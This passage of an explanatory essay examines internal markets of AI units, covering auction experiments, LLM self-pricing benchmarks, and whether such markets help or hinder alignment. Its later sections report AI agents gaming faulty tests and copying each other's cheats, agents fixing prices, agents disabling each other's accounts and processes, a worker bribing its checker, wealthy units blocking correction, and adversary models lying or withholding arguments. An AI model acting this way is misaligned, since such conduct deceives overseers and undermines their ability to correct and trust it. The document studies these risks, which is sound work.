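| Models in the market | Runner-up's valuation below the winner's | Winner's shading | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar generalists | 7.7% | 12.3% | 0.4% |
| Four diverse generalists | 17.1% | 19.8% | 1.2% |
| Two generalists, two niche models | 15.9% | 22.3% | 0.8% |
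| One generalist, three niche models | 35.6% | 29.1% | 5.1% |

These figures come from one auction per prompt, so they are weak evidence about long chains. In a chain, shading also reduces the previous unit's income. If ten buyers in a row each shaded by 12.3%, only 27% of the final reward would reach the first seller before subtracting costs, and only 3% would if each shaded by 29.1%.

Uneven competition among buyers could also lead a unit to choose the wrong action. Suppose one action produces a state worth 100 to a single strong buyer, who needs to bid only 60 to win. Another produces a state worth 80 to two equal buyers, who bid almost 80. The unit earns more from the second action, although the first is better for the system.

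### Three tests with language models

The translation market had no language models, so the DeepMind researchers also built three markets that used them. In News Market, units answer questions about 1,000 corporate scandals, which are invented so that the answers cannot come from the models' training. There are four kinds of source, each with different documents, and two units with different search instructions compete to search each kind. Other units write the final answer. One question asks for a risk figure from a technical study but gives only a critic's social-media handle. The critic's post names a chief executive, a news story links that person to a company and a study, and the study contains the figure, 22%.

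HotpotQA questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Ten units each hold one paragraph, eight of which are distractions, and three others can answer.

The single agents in the table could use the same sources and had the same limit on steps. Every unit in the markets ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. Costs are in US cents per task.

| Method | News Market | Cost | HotpotQA | Cost |
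|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.4% | 0.035 | 84.8% | 0.042 |
| Single agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 1.060 | 91.2% | 1.677 |
| Market, mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.102 | 85.0% | 0.344 |
| Market, PPO | 40.0% | 0.053 | 58.0% | 0.292 |

On News Market, the market with mirror descent scored 25 points higher than a single agent on the same model, at about three times the cost. On HotpotQA the two tied, but the market cost eight times as much. The PPO market did worse than the single agent on both tasks. On News Market it averaged only 1.85 steps per question, compared with 3.12 for mirror descent, so the search units probably bid too little and the answer was written before the evidence was complete.

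The third test used Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. Three units could propose a solution, three could check it and three could correct it. Another unit, the submitter, bid to hand in the current answer, so work continued only if another unit outbid it.

The market solved 74.83% of the problems, compared with 72.59% for a language model prompted to decide when to continue. A single attempt solved 69.17%, and always making two corrections solved 71.80%. The market and the prompted model made corrections about equally often, 0.28 and 0.24 times per problem. The market's lead was statistically significant but small. PPO trained these bidders, so it can work in at least some cases, although it failed on the other two tasks.

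In all three tests, the market's bidders had practised on the task, while the agents and the prompted router had not. Using a router trained on the same practice tasks would have made the comparison fairer.

### How much did the assessor do?

The markets also had help from a central language model, called the assessor. Before each News Market or HotpotQA auction, it read the work so far and rated each unit's usefulness from 0 to 10. Each bidding network was a table with 12 entries, one for each possible score and one for whether the unit already owned the state, and did not read the text itself. The researchers also constrained the networks so that a higher score never produced a lower valuation.

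In News Market, the assessor's prompt gave much of the correct order in which the units should work. The assessor had to score the answer-writing unit 0 or 1 until the necessary facts were available, and give high scores to the sources that held the missing facts. The assessor therefore did much of the planning, and the bidders mainly learned how much money each score was worth.

The assessor was also expensive. It accounted for nearly half the market's cost on News Market and about 94% on HotpotQA.

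The researchers could have tested what the auctions added by giving each turn to the unit with the highest score. If this had also reached 73.4% on News Market, bidding would have contributed nothing to accuracy there. The PPO results show that bad bids can lose the benefit of the assessor's advice, but they don't show that bidding can do better than simply following that advice.

### Can a language model price its own work?

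A simpler design would ask each language model how likely it is to succeed and how much its work will cost. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, tested this with six models and 93 software-repair tasks. They compared each model's forecasts with what happened when it tried the tasks:

| Model | Stated chance of success | Actual success | Estimated tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
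| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

Actual success rates varied by about 5 percentage points, but the models' stated chances of success varied by more than 30. Every model underestimated its token use, Gemini by a factor of 31. Only the two Claude models predicted their success on individual tasks better than they would have by always giving their average success rate.

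Fradkin and Krishnan then simulated auctions in which a model offered to do a task for a price. It got the job if its price was below a random limit between $0 and $1, and it paid a $2 penalty if it failed. With a stated chance of success p, its break-even price is

price = [token cost + 2 × (1 − p)] / p

This price is $1.16 at GPT-5.2's average forecast of 63.2%, which is above any possible limit even without token costs. It would be 48 cents at the model's actual success rate. GPT-5.2 won only 5.4% of its auctions and earned 0.6 cents per task, but it could have earned 38.5 cents if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve. Gemini's forecast gives a price of about 15 cents. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and made the largest profit of the six, so overconfidence cost less than underconfidence in this simulation.

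When the models compete for the same tasks, however, an overconfident model can crowd out better ones. In a live test on 50 tasks, a market of the six models solved 23, while a central language model that assigned the work to the same six solved 27. The market scored low mainly because Gemini bid aggressively. But the same market had solved 29 in an earlier run, so the four-task difference could easily be chance. Telling each model about its past success rate and overconfidence raised the market's score to 28.

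These models date from 2025, and newer ones may predict their own performance more accurately. Poor predictions are also easier to fix inside a single learning system, which can record every unit's results and correct that unit's forecasts. The DeepMind researchers cited the MarketBench findings as a reason to train bidding networks instead of asking the language models for bids.

### Bidding with costs or plans

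Another option is to ask units only for their costs and judge quality separately. *Markets Not Planners* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in AgentLance, a procurement auction in which units compete to do a job. Units base their bids on their private costs and their own notes on strategy, and an allocator picks the winners using the bids and a public record of past performance. A winner can split its task and subcontract the parts through the same kind of auction.

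The payment rule works like a Vickrey auction in reverse. In the simplest case, two equally good units have costs of 3 and 5 cents. The cheaper one wins and receives 5 cents. It would receive the same if it claimed a cost of 4, and would lose the job if it claimed 6, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

AgentLance did better than single models, central planners and other markets on mathematics, programming, factual questions and agent tasks. Liu, Li and colleagues also showed that a central planner can be easy to manipulate. When a language model assigned all the work, inserting one preference for an agent nearly doubled that agent's share of tasks. But AgentLance's units misjudged their costs and bid poorly, and correcting these errors improved the results.

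A unit's cost can also depend on who did the previous step. A model that continues its own work can reuse text it has already processed, while a different model has to process that text from scratch, so choosing the cheapest model for each step may not give the cheapest workflow. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a procurement auction that accounts for this and still gives providers no reason to misreport their costs.

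In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), models bid with short plans instead of prices. Four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each propose a plan for the task. The system estimates each plan's cost from its length and the model's price per token, and its value partly from the other models' assessments. It provisionally picks the plan with the best balance of the two. Cheaper models can then revise their plans, using examples of plans that won or lost similar auctions, before the system makes its final choice.

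The aim was to use small models only where they are good enough. The smallest model was about 90% as accurate as the largest on the easiest search and coding tasks, but only about 21% as accurate on the hardest. The auctions reduced use of the largest model by 52% and total cost by 35%, with slightly better accuracy than the largest model alone. The smallest models won more often as the record of past auctions grew. They received no payment for winning, so they had nothing to gain from bid shading.

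## Would an internal market make an AI system easier or harder to align?

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. In an internal market, units bid for profit, so the designer has to make their profit depend on serving those goals. No published experiment appears to have compared the alignment of an internal market with that of a monolithic model. Both sides of the argument therefore rely on theory, small tests and experiments with separate AI agents that trade or share work.

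### A record of who earned what

Trading in an internal market leaves a record, so if the system does something harmful, an overseer can look up which unit acted, what it paid for the right to act, and which unit paid for the result. An ordinary neural network has no such record, because a huge number of weights contribute to every action. Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, suggests that a general AI made up of many agents might be easier to interpret and more flexible than a single agent, though harder to fine-tune.

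But the accounts don't record the reasons for payments. In Holland's classifier systems, an idle rule could earn as much as the rule that did the work, so the two would look equally productive. The accounts are also less useful if each unit is a large language model, because they narrow the search to one unit that may be as hard to understand as a monolithic model. Units that are short programs or written prompts are easier to check.

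Trade in information could leave gaps in the record of why units bid as they did. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest a market in which language models bid to read parts of a shared text, so that each contribution can be credited more precisely. A buyer can't judge what a passage is worth without reading it, but after reading it, the buyer no longer needs to pay. Their solution is to have a second language model inspect the passage and place the bid, then delete that model's context. This protects the seller but destroys the best evidence of why the buyer made its bid. To preserve that evidence, an overseer would have to keep a copy of the context that no unit could read.

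### Overseers as customers

The money in an internal market normally comes from a reward function that the designer writes. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose replacing that function with a group of consumers who bid for the states they want. They think this could suit feedback from people with different views.

Suppose three people oversee a coding agent. One pays 60 for a working program, another pays 30 if the code is readable, and the third pays 20 if the agent leaves unrelated files alone. A quick fix that works but meets neither of the other conditions sells for 60, while a careful one that satisfies everyone sells for 110, so units can spend up to 50 more on producing the careful one. A fourth person who cares about security can add a bid without anyone redesigning the reward.

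This arrangement gives more influence to overseers with larger budgets. Each overseer also has an incentive to let others pay, because a secure program benefits all of them whoever buys it. The most serious problem is that overseers can pay only for what they notice, and letting them set the reward doesn't make the work easier to check. If a program with a hidden flaw looks the same as a sound one, both sell for 110, and the flawed one is more profitable if it costs less to write.

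### Correcting the system by adding a trader

The alignment researcher Abram Demski uses the term "complete feedback" for a system in which the trainer can make any change they want. Ordinary reinforcement learning lacks this property. For example, suppose a system is meant to do what its user wants but has learned to do whatever makes the user press an approval button. As long as the reward comes from the button, every reward is consistent with the goal of getting the button pressed, so no reward can rule that goal out.

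If a harmful trader in a market pushes up a price by buying ten contracts, the trainer could add a trader that sells ten and pushes the price back down. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also make the broader claim that traders could profit by improving any part of a learning system, but this holds only if the incentives are correctly designed. They acknowledge that the claim is informal and still needs precise results.

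The condition about incentives is hard to meet. Suppose a flawed reward lets the harmful trader gain 2 per round. A trader that takes the other side of its bets loses 2 per round, so a starting balance of 100 runs out after 50 rounds, when the harmful trader is 100 richer. The opposing trader can support itself only if the reward is already higher for the corrected behaviour. Otherwise the trainer has to keep supplying it with money or delete the harmful trader, which doesn't require a market. Either way, the trainer first has to identify the harmful trader.

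### AI safety via market making

Evan Hubinger used a different kind of market to try to get trustworthy answers from a model. The proposal, *AI safety via market making* (2020), builds on AI safety via debate, in which models argue against each other and a person judges them. It trains two models, a predictor and an adversary. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure is as follows:

1. The predictor estimates how likely the person will think "yes" is at the end of the procedure.
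2. The adversary writes an argument meant to change this prediction as much as possible.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new prediction.
4. The two models repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing. The person then reads the arguments and gives a final estimate.

Training pushes each of the predictor's estimates towards the person's final one. The adversary's reward for each step is the size of the change it caused:

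reward = |new prediction − old prediction|

For example, suppose the question is whether a bridge design is safe. The predictor starts at 0.7. The adversary claims that the report has no load test, the prediction falls to 0.3, and the adversary earns 0.4. It then finds the load test in an appendix, the prediction rises to 0.8, and it earns 0.5. If nothing else changes the prediction and the person also settles on 0.8, training moves the predictor's first prediction toward 0.8. After enough training, its first prediction should match the opinion that the person would hold after hearing every relevant argument. The designers then keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

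The predictor and the adversary form an internal market only by analogy, because neither model has any wealth or pays the other. The predictor resembles a market maker that sets a price, and the adversary resembles a trader who profits by moving it.

The adversary must be "myopic", meaning it maximizes only its reward for the current step. Suppose it has two arguments for "yes" and two for "no", each strong enough to change the odds by a factor of ten, and the prediction starts at 0.5. A myopic adversary presents both arguments for "yes" together, which moves the prediction to 0.99, then both arguments for "no", which moves it back. It earns 0.98 in total. An adversary that plans ahead can alternate between the two sides, moving the prediction by 0.41 four times, and earn 1.64. It can therefore earn more by holding back information. Hubinger thinks this kind of myopia should be fairly easy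 to verify, because a checker only has to detect whether a model plans over several steps at all.

The adversary could also lie. Hubinger argues that it can later profit from exposing its own lie, since doing so changes the prediction again. To help it do this, he lets it question and inspect a saved copy of the version that told the lie. This doesn't protect against a deceptive predictor, so Hubinger adds separate checks for that model. The method could also settle on a wrong answer if people find a false argument more convincing than the true ones.

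A commenter on the proposal questions how much the method can accomplish. Suppose a person has to learn the sum of a long list of numbers, and each argument can show the sum of only two. A debate can focus on the one part of the sum where the models' answers differ, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, but in market making the person has to see the whole calculation. Hubinger's revised version lets the adversary query the predictor on other questions, so an argument could cite its answers to smaller sums. But wrong answers could then support each other. The predictor's answer that 9 − 4 = 6 might rest on its answer that 6 + 4 = 9, and vice versa.

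### Market making with language models

In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes (2024) showed that language models could play both roles in a toy version, but did not train them. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested a larger version, also without training, in which the same model played both roles and no person took part. Each exchange ended when the last three predictions were within 0.2 of each other, or after ten judgments. The researchers compared the accuracy of the first and final judgments.

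They used 16 models and five sets of questions, on common misconceptions, everyday dilemmas, general knowledge and two kinds of moral judgment. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Models | Misconceptions | Dilemmas | General knowledge | Moral common sense | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.74 | +1.19 | +0.99 | +1.77 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.08 | +6.05 | +6.67 | +6.05 | +9.99 |
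| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.00 | +1.14 | +0.89 | +0.66 | −0.86 |

Results varied a lot around the averages. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Qwen3-8B gained at least 11 points on all five sets, while the two gpt-oss models each lost accuracy on four.

Gho and colleagues report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but it also gave each model more time to think and several chances to change its answer. A fairer baseline would have been the same model reconsidering its answer as many times without an adversary. The test is even weaker evidence about safety, because the researchers assumed that both models took part in good faith. Hubinger's proposal is meant for models that might deceive people, and it has not yet been tested on them.

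### What has gone wrong so far

The arguments against internal markets concern what units might do for money. Some of these problems have already appeared in internal markets, while others have appeared only among separate AI agents:

| Problem | In internal markets | Among separate AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money without doing the intended work | Observed | Observed |
| Collapsing prices | Observed | Observed |
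| Cheating that spreads from one agent to others | Predicted | Observed |
| Agreements to fix prices | Predicted | Observed |
| Rich units that block corrections | Predicted | Not tested in these studies |

### Selection for wealth

A market keeps the units that earn the most, and their earnings depend on the reward signal, even if that signal doesn't measure what the designer intended. In Baum and Durdanovic's economy, units neglected the puzzles when they found easier ways to get money. In Pilgrim and colleagues' bankruptcy experiment, per-token charges favoured prompts that made the agents less accurate.

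Any system, including a monolithic policy, can go wrong in this way if it learns from a flawed reward. A market may make the problem harder to correct, because bankruptcy limits how much a unit can lose. Suppose honest program repairs earn an average of 60, while a unit that cheats on the tests earns 95. If an audit catches one cheat in ten and takes back the reward, cheating still earns 85.5 on average. To bring this below 60, the fine for each detected cheat must exceed 255. But a unit with a balance of 100 can't pay more than 100, so cheating still earns an average of 75.5. Bankruptcy would remove that unit, but by then the system may have copied it.

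Wealth could also help a unit resist correction. Suppose the right to act is worth 60 to a unit with a balance of 10,000, and the designer adds a safer unit that can bid at most 100. The rich unit can afford to bid 101 and lose 41 each time for 243 rounds, while the newcomer earns nothing and pays rent. Only a unit that plans ahead would have reason to do this, and the overpayments would gradually make other units richer. The designer could also limit how much wealth any unit may hold. In the Economy of Minds generalist test, one versatile unit did not take over, but it could not change its bid.

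The danger would be greater if units could also buy votes on what the system should value. A rich unit could then vote for rewards that only it could earn. Making each extra vote more expensive than the last would reduce this advantage.

Baum's rule that all sales must be voluntary prevents some kinds of damage, but it also lets the current owner refuse to give up control. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest charging the owner rent to discourage this. At a rent of 1% per step, the owner's wealth takes 69 steps to halve, which is too slow in an emergency. Overseers would need a way to stop the system without having to buy anything.

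### Cheating that spreads

If cheating earns a unit money, other units may copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI agents copy each other's cheating, from 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. These agents had no bids, prices or wealth, so the experiments did not test an internal market.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code for specific test inputs, and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

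In the first round, 33% of team members cheated even though the record was still empty, with no examples of cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading this sentence. Only 4 of 68 team members cheated when the record was empty and the instructions left the sentence out.

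Rejecting a cheat often failed to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In another, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did so when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the decision. This is likely because even a rejected cheat shows other agents a method that works.

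Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30% of agents were cheating, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

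The results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

A less controlled example comes from a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), one agent found an exploit in the scoring system, which spread through a shared library of successful submissions and later through messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted the exploit under competitive pressure, while others reported it.

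An internal market might spread cheating faster, because a payment could work like an "accepted" label. In markets that copy their richest units, as Economy of Minds does, new units could also inherit a profitable cheat without choosing to adopt it. A designer could delay payment until after hidden tests and keep rejected work away from other units, but nobody appears to have tested these measures in an internal market.

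### Collusion, price collapse and fake sellers

Units could also make money by agreeing not to compete. Suppose a job is worth 100 to each of two units. If they compete, the price approaches 100. If they agree to bid 10 and take turns, each makes a profit of 90 on every second job, and the unit that sold them the work gets only 10 per job.

A deal between a worker and its checker would be more dangerous. Suppose the worker earns 100 if its work is accepted, and the checker earns 10 for reporting a fault. The worker can pay the checker 30 to keep quiet about faulty work. Both gain, and the payment conserves money. A designer could prevent this particular deal by allowing payments only through auctions.

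Agents in a pricing game have already agreed to fix prices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods at the same cost to each of them, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They also used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny when they couldn't communicate directly.

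Removing private messages may therefore not be enough, especially if all the units run on the same model. Anthropic found that such agents often make the same choices. In one test, 18 of 30 agents gave a code branch the same name. The units in Economy of Minds also share one model, but they can't fix prices because they don't choose their bids.

Agents with conflicting goals can also sabotage each other. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about the others. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts to kill each other's processes. But with the newer Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. A market with one owner at a time prevents most such conflicts, but a wide market, in which several units act at once, would need firm limits on what each unit may change.

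Too much competition can also be harmful. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five firms that sold the same product for up to 365 days. Customers bought from the cheapest firm they could see. When each customer compared three firms, 13 of the 15 firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt over three simulations, as did 10 of the 15 run by GPT-5.4. The firms had undercut each other until prices fell below cost. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt. Telling the firms to keep prices above cost helped in some settings. But when each customer compared all five firms, more than 65% of the firms went bankrupt whichever model ran them, even if all five had this instruction.

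The DeepMind translation market collapsed for the opposite reason, because it lacked competing buyers. The price war in Agent Bazaar is more relevant to procurement auctions such as AgentLance.

The second Agent Bazaar simulation had 12 buyers and 12 sellers of used cars. Some of the sellers were fakes controlled by one dishonest agent, which advertised poor cars as good ones. When a fake seller's reputation fell too low, the agent replaced it with a new seller with a fresh reputation. Three fake sellers took less than 5% of revenue, and nine took between 10% and 17%, depending on the buyers' model. In a test with six fake sellers, telling buyers to check prices and reputations more carefully cut the fake sellers' share by about 30%.

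Karten and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on both simulations, and it did better than all the larger models they tested. Agent Bazaar simulates separate businesses and customers, so it doesn't test an internal market either. Fake identities should be easier to prevent inside a single learning system, because the designer controls how units enter. But if the system gives every newcomer free money, units would still gain by re-entering under new identities.

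### Does a market have goals of its own?

A market may not have clear goals as a whole, even if each of its units does. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and a system that has one always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Some theorists argue that any system without a utility function can be exploited, meaning led through a series of trades that leaves it with less than it started with. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) offers markets as a counterexample, because nobody can exploit a market this way if every unit refuses trades that make it worse off. But the market's choices also depend on how wealth is divided among its units, which an outsider may not be able to see.

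Suppose unit A values an hour of processor time at 2 and a test run at 1, while unit B values the hour at 1 and the test run at 2. Together they own 100 hours and 100 test runs. An outsider offers 20 hours in exchange for 30 test runs.

| A owns | B owns | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 100 test runs | B would lose 60 in value, and A would have to give it 60 hours to make up for this | They refuse |
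| 100 hours and 50 test runs | 50 test runs | A gives up 30 in value and gains 40 | A accepts |

The system's total holdings and the offer are the same in both cases, but the answers differ, so no utility function based on the totals can explain them. Even if the two divisions of wealth are treated as different outcomes, the market has no preference between them, because neither unit would agree to give its wealth away.

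This makes testing harder, because a market that behaves safely today may make different choices after wealth has moved between units, even if no unit has changed. One solution is to stop all payments before testing and keep them stopped during use, as Qi and colleagues do after training, but then the system can't learn from its earnings while in use.

Wentworth later changed position. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that a market without a utility function misses opportunities, which gives its members a reason to make contracts. In their example, two people share a pizza and either can veto a change. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy last and the other ranks it first. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, the first person refuses. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, the second refuses. If these are the only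 trades offered, a pair that starts with mushroom keeps it, although both would rather have pepperoni.

They can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some vetoes. One agrees to accept anchovy in place of mushroom, and the other agrees to accept pepperoni in place of anchovy. To keep the deal fair, they let chance decide whether each promise takes effect, with probabilities that leave the expected amount of anchovy unchanged, so the overall result is less mushroom and more pepperoni. If the members keep making such contracts until no more gains are possible, the group behaves as if it had a single utility function.

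Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof. It assumes that the members can make binding contracts and that they agree about which offers are likely. Units in most internal markets can't make contracts, but language models that can write to each other might find ways to do so.

The question matters for safety because a system with gaps in its preferences might be easier to switch off, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using such gaps to design AI systems that don't resist shutdown. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, the units would have a reason to close the gaps by making contracts, unless the designer could prevent it. Banning side deals between units might therefore help keep a market from turning into a single agent with its own goals, and would also make collusion harder.
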